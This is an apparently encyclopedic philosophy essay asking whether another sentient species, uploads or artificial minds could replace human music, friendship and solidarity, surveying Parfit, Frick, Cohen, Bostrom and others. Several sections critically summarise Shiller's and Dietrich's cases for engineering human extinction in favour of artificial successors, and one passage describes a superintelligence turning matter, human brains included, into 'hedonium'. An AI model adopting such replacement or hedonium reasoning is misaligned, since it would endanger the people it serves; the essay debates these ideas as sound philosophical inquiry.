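# Whether another sentient species could replace human music, friendship and solidarity

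## What is being asked, and the distinctions it needs

Humans make music, form friendships and stand by one another against injustice, and most people think the world is better for it. Would the world be any worse if another species did these things instead? This question belongs to value theory, the study of what is good and why. Philosophers have mostly discussed it indirectly, while writing about human extinction.

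Suppose that people everywhere freely decide to have no more children. The last generation lives comfortably to old age, and *Homo sapiens* dies out. Millions of years later, another social animal has spread across the Earth. Its members are intelligent and sentient, meaning that they have experiences that feel good or bad to them. In the evenings they gather to make long patterned sounds, only for the sake of making and hearing them. They keep the same companions for decades and grieve when one of them dies. When a strong group seizes a weak group's food stores, others who have lost nothing themselves stop work until the strong group gives the food back. None of them has ever heard of human beings. What, if anything, has the world lost?

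In a *replacement*, humanity ceases to exist and another intelligent, sentient species exists in its place. The case excludes pain, coercion and early death because people can object to those without a theory of culture.

Replacement by another sentient species raises three questions. The first is whether the successors would have music, friendship and solidarity at all, which depends partly on facts about them and partly on whether the sounds they make count as music or only resemble it. The second is whether anything of value would still be missing if they had all three in full. The third is whether anyone may bring about a replacement, or whether people ought to resist one.

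An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. Someone may think the successors' world lacks nothing and still hold that killing eight billion people to make room for it would be a monstrous crime. Someone else may think the loss of human music would be irreparable but see no duty to keep having children to preserve it. Eric Dietrich argues in Philosophy Now's *After The Humans Are Gone* that the best thing for humans and for the rest of life on Earth would be for people to develop intelligent machines and then bring about their own extinction. Derek Shiller reaches a similar conclusion. As Finneron-Burns summarizes his argument in *‘Humanity’*, artificial minds would live much better lives than humans, so people should engineer human extinction and spend the resources on creating and sustaining such minds. That argument needs one premise about whose lives would be better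 and another about what the prospect of better lives permits people to do, and a reader can accept the first without the second.

### Kinds, varieties and instances

In a sentence such as "music would survive", "music" can mean at least three things. It can mean a *kind of good*, a type of valuable thing described without naming who has it. It can mean the *human variety*, the form that kind takes in creatures with human senses, bodies and lives. Or it can mean a *particular instance*, such as one song, one friendship or one tradition.

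| | Kind of good | Human variety | Particular instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | Patterned sound that creatures make and attend to for its own sake | Music that suits human ears, voices and breath | Schubert's *Winterreise* |
| Friendship | A lasting bond in which each cares about the other for the other's own sake | Friendship between creatures who talk, eat together and live some eighty years | Montaigne's friendship with Étienne de La Boétie |
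| Solidarity | Standing with others against an injustice, at some cost to oneself | Strikes and boycotts by people who need wages and food | The Gdańsk shipyard strike of August 1980, which began over the sacking of a crane operator |

In the opening case, the kinds survive by stipulation, but every instance has gone. Whether the variety survives is a matter of luck. If the successors hear only frequencies above the human range, *Winterreise* would be nearly silent to them even if somebody could play it. Much also depends on how broadly the kind is defined. Ants have friendship if it means any repeated cooperation, while defining it as what two people have after thirty years of shared dinners excludes every other species by definition. A fair definition includes whatever makes friendship worth having and leaves out what only happens to accompany it in humans. Much of the philosophical dispute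 is about which features belong in which group.

A thing has *final value* if it is valuable for its own sake and not only for what it brings about. Johann Frick claims that humanity itself has final value. A thing is *irreplaceable* if a substitute with equally valuable qualities would not fully make up for its loss, as another child does not make up for one who has died. A thing can have final value without being irreplaceable. The pleasure of a warm bath has final value if anything does, yet tomorrow's bath makes up for the one somebody missed today. So even if music matters for its own sake, it doesn't follow that anyone should mind something equally good replacing human music.

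Finneron-Burns contrasts the Great Sphinx of Giza with a forest. People can respect the Sphinx without wanting more sphinxes, and she thinks it plausible that it owes its great value to being the only one. A forest's trees die, so whoever wants the forest to last has to plant new ones. Musical traditions last in the same way. When singers die, their pupils take over, and nobody thinks this betrays the tradition. Replacing humanity is more like losing the whole forest and having another grow on the site much later, with trees that may be just as fine.

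In *The Afterlife* (2012), the philosopher Scheffler distinguishes valuing a thing from believing it valuable. Someone who values a thing believes it valuable, but is also prone to emotions about it, sees those emotions as merited, and is disposed to treat facts about it as reasons for action. Someone could therefore believe that a successor species' music is as good as any ever made, yet value only human music. One of the points in dispute is whether such a person has noticed a real loss or has only reported an attachment.

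### Where the question comes from

The question grows out of arguments about extinction that were made without a successor species in mind. Parfit (1984), on the closing pages of *Reasons and Persons*, compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He says most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99 per cent war, but he believes the difference between the two wars is very much greater. His reason is that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, so total destruction might cut off nearly all of human history.

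Parfit names two groups who would agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of happiness, would point to all the happiness that extinction would prevent. Others see little value in a mere sum of happiness and care about what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called the "ideal goods", which are the sciences, the arts, and moral progress towards a wholly just world-wide community. They would think extinction extremely bad because the highest achievements in these areas would have come in future centuries. Parfit reports both arguments without choosing between them.

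Neither group has a reason that requires *Homo sapiens*, unless no other species could take its place. Happy successors would add to the sum of happiness, and successors who did science and made music would achieve ideal goods. The billion habitable years are as open to them as to anyone. Sidgwick thought that people who reflect coolly can justify the importance they give to knowledge or beauty only by its contribution to the happiness of sentient beings, which would include the successors.

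The ideal goods on the list are rather public. Music falls under the arts, and solidarity comes close to the struggle for a just community, but friendship is missing and is hard to describe as an achievement. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Scheffler (2018) bases the case for wanting humanity to continue on people's existing attachments. His examples of what would vanish are more everyday: singing, dancing, close friendship, family celebrations, jokes, kindness and displays of solidarity.

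The claim that extinction would be a loss to the world, whoever is left to feel it, has a plain statement in a newspaper essay by the philosopher Todd May. May (2018), in *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?*, argues that human beings bring things to the planet that other animals cannot: wonder at the world, literature, music, painting, science. If the species died out, all of that would go. A sceptic may object that there would then be nobody for whom it was a loss. May answers that people take up these practices because they find them good, that the goodness is what draws them, and that the world is therefore poorer when the practices stop. The sceptic can press on and say that this is only so from a human viewpoint, which would have gone too. May grants it, and replies that the whole inquiry, the sceptic's part included, takes place within a human viewpoint. (He then weighs all this against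 the suffering that people inflict on animals, and suspects that human extinction might be a tragedy and a good thing at once.)

This seems an acceptable answer to someone who imagines an empty planet. But "the practices stop" has two meanings, and the difference shows only when another species replaces humans. The claim is false of the successors' world if it means that nobody engages in practices of that kind any more, but true if it means that the very practices humans now take part in have ended. May's later writing leans towards the first reading. Ian James Kidd, reviewing May's book *Should We Go Extinct?* in Daily Philosophy's *Better for Us if You Leave Now*, quotes May's condition for the loss being real: "If we are the only beings that can appreciate art and science". The replacement case removes that condition, so the argument doesn't settle whether there would be a loss. In *5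 Vital, Moral Questions About Perpetuating the Human Race*, May also writes that the world would lose something if it no longer had "a species" whose members reflect on who they are and shape their lives accordingly, a description that need not be limited to humans.

### Which part of the extinction debate is at issue

The philosopher Émile P. Torres distinguishes *Going Extinct*, the process or event of dying out, from *Being Extinct*, the condition that follows. On an *equivalence view*, extinction is bad only insofar as Going Extinct is bad, through suffering or lives cut short. On a *further-loss view*, Being Extinct is also bad, because of what will then never exist. Torres imagines a graph of how bad things are as a catastrophe kills more and more people. At the last death, the line levels off on an equivalence view but jumps on a further-loss view. Pro-extinctionists think things improve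 from that point.

Equivalence theorists, including Torres with some qualifications, hold that if the last generation simply had no children, nothing bad happened, whatever came afterwards, because nobody suffered or died early. The question about music and friendship is therefore mainly for people with further-loss views, and their answers depend on what they think the further loss is. If it is happiness, happy successors make up for it. If it is the existence of art and friendship as kinds of good, the successors make up for that too. If it is our particular music and the projects people left unfinished, the successors don't make up for it unless they somehow take up that music and those projects.

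Writers on extinction rarely have to choose among these, because they usually imagine that nobody comes after us. *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, a Daily Nous post in which Torres invited philosophers to take a survey, raised the possibility that a new species of humans could replace us. But one of the survey's authors explained in the comments that most of the questions assumed *terminal extinction*, in which the population falls to zero permanently and leaves no successors.

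Redefining "humanity" does not help much. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, who write on threats to humanity's survival, use the word broadly enough to include suitable successors, so on their usage a replacement need not count as extinction. Finneron-Burns reserves it for human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. In one of her cases, the reverse of replacement, a virus destroys people's ability to reason, and human beings live on without complex language, art, music or science. She suspects that many people would deny that humanity had survived this. Perhaps so, but the case shows only that human bodies are not enough, and it leaves open whether reason, culture and flourishing would be enough without them.

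### Four successors

How much outlasts humanity depends on who comes next. The animals in the opening case evolved separately and never met a human. A contributor to Edge's *The Last Question*, a collection of questions from scientists and other thinkers, wondered whether another species on Earth might reach similar social and technical sophistication and fill the "biocultural niche we vacated". Such a species could have goods of the same kind and, with luck, something near the human variety, but it could not have any of the human instances.

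*Homo sapiens* could evolve into another species without any generation being the last. The survey calls this *phyletic extinction*. In a comment on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog post *Would it be bad if humanity were to become extinct?*, Iain points out that the species has existed for perhaps 250,000 years and will plausibly have evolved into another within the next million or so. He finds it hard to see why anyone should fight that. Finneron-Burns presumes that most scholars of existential risk would see nothing particularly bad in it either. These reactions may depend partly on how slow the change is. Even if each generation taught its songs to the next, distant descendants might sing nothing that a present-day listener would recognise as a song.

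A third sort of successor inherits human records. The Oxford Uehiro Centre post compares an asteroid strike three hundred years from now with a future in which humans meet spacefaring aliens and interbreed with them. The merger seems far preferable to the author, even if the asteroid kills instantly and painlessly. In a third case, the asteroid strikes, but alien archaeologists later recover human knowledge and culture from libraries and computer networks, which become part of a wider, galactic conversation. The author likes this less than the merger but does not think it a catastrophe, and concludes that much of the harm of extinction comes from ending a cultural conversation.

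These are one person's intuitions, and the asteroid and merger cases differ in more than one way. Iain objects that the asteroid is bad for actual people, who have projects and desires, while the merger presumably is not. Removing the pain does not remove that difference. The author replies that collective projects can matter as well as individual ones. That is fair, but only the archaeologist case separates culture from the fate of the people who had it. In that case a particular instance, such as the score of a string quartet, outlasts everyone who played it. It is a separate question whether a score without players preserves the music or only evidence of it.

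The last candidates are artificial minds and uploads. An artificial mind counts as a successor only if it is sentient, and whether a machine could be sentient is disputed. Finneron-Burns quotes Bostrom's definition of an upload as a mind transferred from a biological brain to a computer that emulates the brain's computational processes; a successful transfer would preserve memories, skills, values and consciousness. If that is possible, two friends could both be uploaded and remain friends, and an existing human friendship would outlast the species. An artificial mind with no human past is more like the separately evolved animal, unless its makers bring it up on human records. But Finneron-Burns points out that uploads in robot bodies would feel no physical pain and catch no diseases, and that they might need to do very little work to survive. Uploads who remembered joining strikes could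 therefore have no wages to strike over.

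## The view that any suitable species could realise the same goods

On the *substitution view*, what matters is that music, friendship and solidarity exist, and it makes no difference which species has them. The argument for it has five steps:

1. Music, friendship and solidarity owe their value to features such as experience, understanding and mutual concern.
2. Belonging to *Homo sapiens* is not one of those features.
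3. Another species could have the features.
4. So another species could realise the same kinds of good.
5. So another species could replace humanity without the loss of anything valuable.

The claim that friends need not belong to the same species is easier to accept than it may look. Suppose a woman learns from a DNA test that her oldest friend comes from a human lineage that split off so long ago that its members cannot have children with *Homo sapiens*, so he is strictly another species. He still remembers her mother's funeral, and she still rings him when something goes wrong. It would be odd for her to conclude that they had never really been friends. But he also has a human face and had something very like a human childhood, and friendship might need those even if it doesn't need the right ancestry.

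The third step is only about what is possible, so it doesn't require any living species to have the features. Greaves writes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that human extinction in the next century or two would plausibly be a catastrophe even from an impartial standpoint, and even if other species survived. Someone who believes in substitution can agree, because the surviving animals might have none of these goods, or much less of them.

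The argument cannot get from its fourth step to its last without a further premise, that *only kinds matter*. On this premise, how good a world is depends on which kinds of good it contains, how much there is of each and how fine the examples are, but never on which particular examples they are. A successor species that had enough of the goods, at a high enough standard, would then leave nothing to regret. Without the premise, someone can accept that a lost work has equals and still regret its loss. Claudio Monteverdi's opera *L'Arianna*, for example, was first performed in Mantua in 1608, and all its music except one lament has since been lost. Other composers could write operas just as good, and some have, but it can still seem a pity that *L'Arianna* is gone.

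One way to reach the premise is to hold that only welfare counts. In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo argues that our reasons to prevent extinction come solely from the welfare of future lives, against theorists who add other values, such as the final value of humanity. If he is right, a song matters only for what it does for those who make and hear it, and a successor's song that did as much would be a full substitute. But a species with no music would then do equally well, as long as other things made it just as well off, and a lover of music would not want to accept that.

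A case of Johann Frick's, reported by Finneron-Burns, challenges the premise. Human beings continue to exist, but in separate generations that each start from scratch, unaware that the last one ever existed. Frick thinks that much of what we mean by "humanity" would then be lost, although the species survives. Yet every generation could sing and make friends, so the same kinds of good would remain. Someone who thinks only kinds matter can reply that music which starts again every eighty years would not develop very far, so the loss is one of quality. This seems right about symphonies, but it is less obvious that friendship would suffer, since every pair of friends starts from scratch anyway.

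### Bostrom, Ord, Tonn and Dietrich

Bostrom states the view most bluntly. In a 2013 paper that Finneron-Burns quotes, he sees no grounds for thinking that the biological concept of a species "tracks what we have reason to value". Humans might evolve, or use technology to change themselves, until they could no longer interbreed with people like us. He thinks this need not be a catastrophe and might be very desirable, depending on what they became. But he would count it as an existential catastrophe if a small human population survived in misery.

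Bostrom defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, but if the ability to interbreed has no bearing on value, it is hard to see why the planet of origin should. Perhaps he only wanted a convenient name for whatever is at risk. His examples are also easier to accept than the separately evolved animals of the opening case, because people who gradually change themselves can keep their songs and friends.

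In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord argues that we should care about humanity because humans are the only beings we know of who respond to moral reasons. If they fail, he writes, the push towards what is best or most just will vanish from the world. He adds that if we "somehow give rise to new kinds of moral agents", his term "humanity" should include them. The animals in the opening case fall outside this definition because nobody gave rise to them. But Ord's reason for caring about humanity still applies to them, because they stop work when a strong group robs a weak one, and so the push towards justice has not vanished. His standard fits solidarity better than music, since a species of superb musicians with no moral sense would not meet it.

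Tonn (2009), in *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction*, is more guarded. He argues from three obligations to future generations, which concern fairness, unfinished business and keeping options open, that an acceptable risk of extinction is 10<sup>-20</sup> or lower. Finneron-Burns quotes him as saying that if future artificial life forms deserve the same ethical consideration as future humans, their numbers belong in the population estimates. The two would then count equally, but only if the condition holds. Finneron-Burns describes unfinished business as a concern to preserve what humans have made and could still make or improve. A species that had never heard of humans could finish human projects only by accident, so it's doubtful that someone with this concern can also believe that only kinds of goods matter.

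Dietrich, writing in Philosophy Now, has a different motive. He argues that humans are causing a mass extinction of other species, and that much human cruelty is evolved, so education won't remove it. He grants that art and science are worth preserving, but thinks they justified keeping humanity going only until artificial intelligence became a real possibility. He wants humans to build "Homo sapiens 2.0", machines with only what is good about humanity, and then to die out.

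Dietrich gives most attention to the objection that sentient machines would make no art. The objector grants them full inner lives but supposes that their makers, hoping to keep them free of ethnic and religious prejudice, have given them a finished scientific picture of the world. The machines never thought the sun was a god, and they know that thunder is only a shock wave. Because they feel no awe, they make no art or profound science and spend their time being good. Dietrich calls this Weinberg's Problem, after the physicist Steven Weinberg's remark that the more comprehensible the universe seems, the more pointless it also seems. He replies that the machines would still face the problems of philosophy. They would not know why consciousness resists explanation or where the sense of free will comes from, and such deep puzzlement can turn into wonder.

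This argument may show that Dietrich's machines could become philosophers, and perhaps eventually musicians, but it gives less reason to think they could be friends. He wants them to view themselves and all other life on Earth "with equal favor", whereas friends favour each other. He no doubt means to rule out racism, not the favouritism of friends. But the same evolved partiality may lie behind both, and a designer who removed one might also remove the other.

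### Human bodies without culture, and culture without human bodies

Two of Finneron-Burns's cases together resemble a controlled comparison. In one, which she calls the Stupid Virus, a virus destroys people's ability to reason. In the other, everyone uploads their mind to a machine, or artificial intelligence becomes conscious, and no *Homo sapiens* remain.

| | Reason, art and science continue | Reason, art and science end |
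|---|---|---|
| **Human bodies remain** | The world as it is | The Stupid Virus |
| **No human bodies remain** | Conscious uploads or machines | An empty planet |

The first case does not depend on a virus. Finneron-Burns notes that people might also lose their intelligence by relying too much on technology or, in an example from Bostrom, evolve to be very numerous and unintelligent. She argues that Parfit's believers in ideal goods should consider the Stupid Virus no better than extinction, since human achievement stops in both.

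The machines in the other case reason, have culture, make discoveries and feel emotions. Anyone who opposes extinction because it prevents good lives from being lived must explain what is wrong with this outcome. Bostrom and Ord, as she reads them, would see nothing wrong with it. People see a disaster when these capacities are lost and human bodies remain, but some see none when the capacities continue without the bodies. This suggests that we value the capacities rather than the bodies.

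The suggestion is weaker than it looks, because the Stupid Virus shows only that the capacities matter, not that they are all that matters. The suggestion therefore depends mostly on the machine case, where reactions differ. Finneron-Burns suspects that many people would object that what matters is culture that human bodies create and flourishing that humans enjoy. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES) (2020)*, a report on preventing AI from causing human extinction, mentions but does not take up the debate over whether humanity would be extinct if only emulations of human minds kept running.

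The machine case also covers two different kinds of successor, uploaded humans and machines with no human past. Uploaded friends could carry on their old conversation, which may be why nothing seems to be missing. Machines with no human past would have no such conversation to continue, so someone who is untroubled by uploads could still object to them.

The Stupid Virus also doesn't remove all three goods equally. Finneron-Burns stipulates that its victims can no longer use complex language or make music. She doesn't say that they stop seeking out particular companions or missing them when they die. If a simple form of friendship survived, someone who cared about friendship would have a reason to prefer the virus to extinction, even though someone who cared only about art and science would not.

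Finneron-Burns challenges people who find the machine case troubling to explain why human bodies matter, apart from what human beings do with them. Including bodies in the definition of humanity, as she eventually does herself, doesn't meet the challenge, because one can then ask why the definition should include them. The challenge is fair to anyone who values the human body as such, but it doesn't apply to a listener who is sorry that nobody will sing *Winterreise* again. That listener has to explain why this song cycle matters when others as good exist, which is not a question about bodies in particular.

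### Shiller's argument for replacement

Someone who believes in substitution could simply claim that replacement would be no loss, but Finneron-Burns thinks such people may have to go further. Human extinction is almost certain eventually, so perhaps they should worry less about delaying it and more about making sure that something conscious and cultured comes afterwards. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (*Bioethics*, 2017) goes further still and argues that people should engineer the extinction themselves. Only one step in the argument concerns whether the goods are transferable.

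| Step | How it relates to the claim that the goods are transferable |
|---|---|
| People will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way they wish. | This is the same claim about one sort of successor, with a prediction about technology added. |
| It will be comparatively easy to leave out human defects. | The successors are now better off than humans, and not just as well off. |
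| People should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when the cost to themselves is comparatively low, even if this changes who will exist. | This is a principle about what people ought to do. |
| The same land, energy and materials would support better lives among artificial creatures than among humans. | Humans and their successors now compete for resources. |
| Humanity could die out gradually and in relative comfort. | This concerns the cost to people already alive. |

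The morally relevant respects in the first step include consciousness, creativity and the ability to form relationships. Shiller's artificial creatures could fall in love and write novels about self-doubt. He assumes without a full defence that artificial minds could be conscious, and he admits that this is controversial.

Shiller argues for leaving out human defects on the grounds that evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy. As a result, people age, want things they can't have and treat one another cruelly. Some philosophers reply that difficulty and limitation give life its depth. Shiller partly agrees, but thinks it very unlikely that humans happen to have just the right amount of misery. If some imperfection is good, designers could include the best amount, and could even make creatures who look for romantic love and usually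 fail to find it.

This answer works better for love than for solidarity. Solidarity requires an injustice to unite against, and designers who created one for this purpose would wrong the creatures who suffered it. If the designers left injustice out, the creatures might be willing to stand by one another but never need to. Shiller could reply that a world with no need for solidarity is better than one with plenty of it, and many strikers would agree. But he would then be giving up the claim that the successors would have everything humans have.

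Shiller defends the moral principle, which he calls the Future Beneficence Principle, most carefully. He starts from the claim, which most people accept, that it would be wrong to enrich ourselves now if future generations would lose far more than we gain, for instance because we heated the planet. But such choices also affect who will be born. People who grow up on the hotter planet would never have existed if their ancestors had chosen differently, so it's hard to say that the choice made their lives worse. Shiller reasons that if the choice is still wrong, it must be because a better-off population could have existed instead. That is equally a reason to choose the better-off population when it is artificial. He adds that almost every policy with long-term effects does some harm along with the good, so if only the harm counted, people could hardly do anything.

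Even if this is right, the principle applies only when the cost to ourselves is comparatively low, and Shiller measures that cost mainly in comfort. He says the last humans need not be lonely, since they would have one another and their artificial progeny for company. This leaves out people's attachment to the practices and traditions they hope will continue, which Scheffler stresses. If the end of those traditions is a cost, it may be a large one. Shiller does mention attachment to the species, but compares it to familiar biases in favour of one's own sex or race. The comparison is fair only if the attachment is not a response to any real value, and an opponent who thinks that particular traditions matter would say that it is.

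The step about resources also applies to successors that aren't artificial. *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity? (2011)* considers aliens who want as much as possible of whatever they think valuable, no matter who has it. They might seek to destroy humanity if that would increase the total. Aliens who value civilisations for their own sake might ideally want ours to reform and survive alongside the others. Few people would feel obliged to give way to the first kind of alien, even if the aliens' calculations were correct.

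In Shiller's calculations of well-being, music and friendship count only so far as they make lives go better. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction (2021)* discusses an extreme version of this thinking, involving *hedonium*, the arrangement of matter that yields the most pleasure per kilogram and second. If maximising pleasure were the whole of morality, a superintelligent machine would have strong moral reasons to turn as much matter as it could into hedonium, including human brains. A universe of hedonium would contain enormous pleasure but no songs or friends, so making the future as happy as possible could eliminate all the goods that substitution was supposed to preserve.

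Shiller does not go nearly this far. He agrees that something of value would be lost if a maximal number of identical artificial creatures used up the whole Earth, however good their lives. He proposes making the creatures varied, and thinks designers could make them more varied than humans are. He also allows that a token number of humans might live on in small communities for the sake of diversity. In that case humanity would not have ended, and people could still sing *Winterreise*.

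He claims only that replacement would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species". He doesn't defend forcing it on people, and he doesn't ask anyone to commit suicide. People who want natural children may have them, and we may do nothing wrong by not replacing ourselves. Improving humans medically seems to him a poor alternative, because it is probably easier to build new lives than to repair old ones, and even perfected humans would need a great deal of food and space.

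Shiller ends by suggesting how a sceptic might resist his argument. The sceptic could deny that people can make artificial minds or could ever know they had done so, hold that we owe future generations very little, or say that humans have a value that nothing else can replace. Shiller finds it hard to see what this value could be. He considers imperfection, diversity and naturalness, and dismisses naturalness as an ad hoc choice. All three are qualities that something else might also have or might lack. He doesn't consider whether an existing thing could be worth keeping because it is that particular thing, so he never argues for the premise that only kinds matter.

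Others have since made parts of this case in public debates about AI. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, sorts speakers' arguments into chains of reasoning and counts 20 optimistic and 16 pessimistic chains on whether advanced AI would be humanity's protector or its successor. Four speakers argue that AI could carry Earth-origin life, and with it a human legacy, beyond the Earth. One proposal is to send human knowledge and DNA into space as a time capsule. Several optimists, however, expect AI to save people from nuclear weapons or engineered diseases, or to live alongside them, and most do not argue that humanity should give way to AI.

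### Whether there is reason to create reasoners

If any single capacity could support the substitution view, it would probably be reason. Bostrom refers to intelligent life, and Ord to beings who respond to moral argument. In *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?* (2025), Clifton examines the proposal that postponing extinction matters because it keeps rational activity going. This proposal is a rival to the utilitarian appeal to total happiness.

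Critics of the utilitarian view object that we have reason to make existing people happy but no reason to create happy people. They also object that the utilitarian cannot explain why it would be terrible to lose a utopian future but not a dystopian one, since a dystopia with enough people might contain more net happiness. Clifton reluctantly argues that the appeal to rational activity faces similar objections, and that they are harder to answer. We have reason to make existing people more rational, but no reason to create rational people. The point about dystopia presumably carries over too, because people who run prison camps also plan and calculate. Instead of returning to the utilitarian view, Clifton recommends that its critics look into another alternative.

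Clifton is writing about human extinction, but his argument should apply to any other reasoners too. If the value of rational activity explained why extinction is bad, a species of intelligent crows would solve the problem, and people about to die out would have a reason to make sure the crows came to exist. If Clifton is right, the value of reasoning gives them no such reason. It gives them no reason to produce more humans either, so the argument doesn't favour humans over crows. Once the crows existed, there would be the same reason to help them think well as there is to help a child.

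His objection poses only a limited problem for Shiller. Shiller can say that somebody will inhabit the future in any case, so the choice is between well-off inhabitants and less well-off ones. A couple who have decided to have a child may have reason to prefer the child with better prospects, even if they had no reason to have a child at all. But if humanity could also end with no successors, Shiller has to explain why that would be worse, and he can't do so just by pointing out how happy the successors would be.

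The same doubt arises about the other goods. People have reason to be good friends to those who exist, and to stand by them when someone treats them unjustly. It would be strange to bring a species into existence so that there would be friendship or solidarity. Music is perhaps an exception, since people sometimes found choirs for the sake of the music.

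## The view that an existing culture is irreplaceable because it is this one

Closing a choir that has sung in the same village for two hundred years seems to need a reason, even though nobody has a duty to found one. Suppose the council offers to disband it and spend the money on a slightly better choir in the next valley. Many people would say no, including some who have never heard the old choir and never will. They can admit that the new choir would be better and still think it wrong to replace a good thing for the sake of a small improvement.

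On the *conservative view*, people have reason to preserve an existing valuable thing even when an equally good or somewhat better substitute is available. The substitution view requires that only kinds of things matter, and someone who holds the conservative view rejects that premise. On this view, the end of human music would be a loss even if a successor species made music as good as any that humans have made.

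### Valuing a thing and valuing what it carries

The view's best-known defender was G. A. Cohen, a Marxist political philosopher who spent much of his career arguing for equality. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias in favour of keeping what has value, even when something of greater value could replace it. The bias covers only what is good, so it gives no reason to keep an unjust law because it is old.

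Cohen opposes the view that valuable things "matter only because of the value that they bear" (quoted in Bader's 2013 review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*). On this view, people can dispense with a valuable thing once the same value is available elsewhere. For example, a collector who cares about paintings only for their beauty will give up any painting for a more beautiful one.

Cohen describes two other ways of valuing something. In *particular* valuing, a person values a thing as the particular valuable thing that it is. In *personal* valuing, a person values it because of its special relation to that person. A widow who keeps her husband's chipped mug values it personally, and she doesn't expect strangers to care about it. A stranger who is glad that Chartres Cathedral still stands, and wouldn't want a finer one in its place, values it as that particular cathedral. (Cohen more briefly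 considers a third idea, that people should accept some things as given and not try to shape everything.)

Most people probably value their own culture both because it is theirs and as the particular thing it is, but the difference matters for replacement. If human music is worth preserving only because it is ours, humans have a partial reason to preserve it, which depends on their own relation to the music. Scheffler's attachment-based reasons for caring about the future are like this. A visitor from another galaxy would have no such reason. But if human music deserves particular valuing, the visitor also has a reason to preserve it, and would be missing something if they were indifferent to its replacement.

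Particular valuing may be no more than affection. Parents would not swap their children for cleverer ones, and most of us admire them for it, but this may tell us about love rather than value. A critic can say the same about cathedrals. To answer the critic, Cohen needs cases in which people favour the existing thing for reasons other than affection. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2022) argues that our judgments about Cohen's own cases do not favour his thesis over standard theories of value, which have no bias towards existing things. People who refuse to swap Chartres for a finer new building may simply think that eight centuries of history make Chartres the more valuable of the two. The paper then offers another case, called Mirrored Histories, that does favour the thesis, but only for those who share Cohen's attitude, so it is unlikely to convince anyone who has no wish to keep the old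 choir.

### History, uniqueness or relationship

Suppose the successors, who have never heard of Schubert, happen to compose *Winterreise* note for note. Their song cycle sounds exactly like his, so anything still missing from their world can't be the quality of the music.

Christopher Grau's work on irreplaceability suggests that something would be missing. In *Irreplaceability and Unique Value* (2004), he argues that a thing we regard as irreplaceable has a final value that depends on its extrinsic properties, which are facts about how it relates to other things, such as its history. Schubert began *Winterreise* in 1827, the year before he died, setting poems by Wilhelm Müller. The successors' songs have no connection with either man, so they are different songs, no matter how similar they sound. Grau's *Love and History* (2010) connects the historical character of love with the irreplaceability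 of the person loved. A perfect duplicate of a man's oldest friend would have the same jokes and laugh, but it would not be the person who drove through the night to collect him from hospital.

Erich Hatala Matthes argues in *History, Value, and Irreplaceability* (2013) that historical significance doesn't necessarily make an object irreplaceable. He thinks historically significant objects are valuable because they connect us with the past, and often more than one object can do that. If a museum loses one Roman coin from a hoard of thousands, it can display another that connects visitors with Rome just as well. So an old folk song isn't irreplaceable merely because it is old. But if every human song, instrument and score were lost, nothing left could connect anyone with the people who made them.

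*Winterreise* might instead be irreplaceable because there is only one. In *Uniqueness, Intrinsic Value, and Reasons* (2023), Gwen Bradford points out a tension between the idea that uniqueness makes a thing more valuable and the idea that we have reason to promote what is good. If a collector owns the last two copies of a stamp, and one would be much more valuable without the other, she seems to have a reason to burn the other. The same idea has odd results for species. If human music were more valuable for being the only music, the discovery of musicians on a distant planet would make Bach's cantatas less valuable, and humans would have some reason to hope that no one else in the galaxy made music.

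People's relationship to human music can explain why those now alive mind the prospect of losing it. It is less clear how that relationship could explain a loss that remains after the last human has died, when nobody has it any more. History seems the best of the three explanations because it distinguishes *Winterreise* from a perfect copy without making the original's value depend on what exists elsewhere or on who is left to care.

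### Frick on the survival of humanity

Cohen's idea is easiest to accept for buildings and paintings. But Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, names both Cohen and Frick as philosophers who think humanity itself can be a proper object of conservative valuing. In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) contrasts two reasons for wanting humanity to survive. One is that there would be more happy lives. The other, which Frick defends, is that humanity has final value and the fitting response to that value is to sustain humanity into the future.

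Frick also replies to what he calls the Argument from Additional Lives, which holds that if the point of avoiding extinction is to have more happy people, it would be no worse for many trillions of them to live at once and then go extinct than for the same number to live over a far longer period. Frick answers that a reason to make humanity last longer need not be a reason to have more people alive at any one time. We can cherish, protect, respect and savour a thing that has final value without wanting more instances of it. For example, someone who loves the Great Barrier Reef can want it to survive without wanting a second one off Portugal.

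To explain why humanity has this value, Frick mentions its sense of history, its responsiveness to moral reasons, its powers of reasoning and complex speech, and its "ability to produce and appreciate art, music, and scientific knowledge". He calls these capacities unique. They may be unique now, but they are all general, and a successor species could have every one. Taken alone, the list gives a reason to preserve whoever has these capacities, which is close to what Bostrom and Ord believe.

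Frick could reply that the features that make a thing valuable need not be unique to it. Chartres is worth preserving for its glass, its height and its proportions. Other cathedrals have fine glass too, but the reason to preserve Chartres is still a reason to preserve that particular building. Similarly, humanity could be worth preserving for capacities that other species might share, and the thing to preserve would still be humanity. This seems a good reply, but it relies on Cohen's principle. A reader who accepts Frick's list but rejects the principle has no reason to prefer humanity to equally capable successors.

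Finneron-Burns raises a different difficulty with Frick's remark about not wanting more instances. If the remark is about humanity, it makes little sense, because there can't be more than one humanity if the word means all human beings collectively, even those living independently on different planets. The remark makes better sense about individual humans, since we can respect their value without wanting more of them. But then we could respect the value of every human being and still let humanity die out by not having children, a conclusion Frick has told her he does not intend. She makes the same point by comparing the Great Sphinx with a forest, since humanity, like the forest, lasts only if new members replace those that die.

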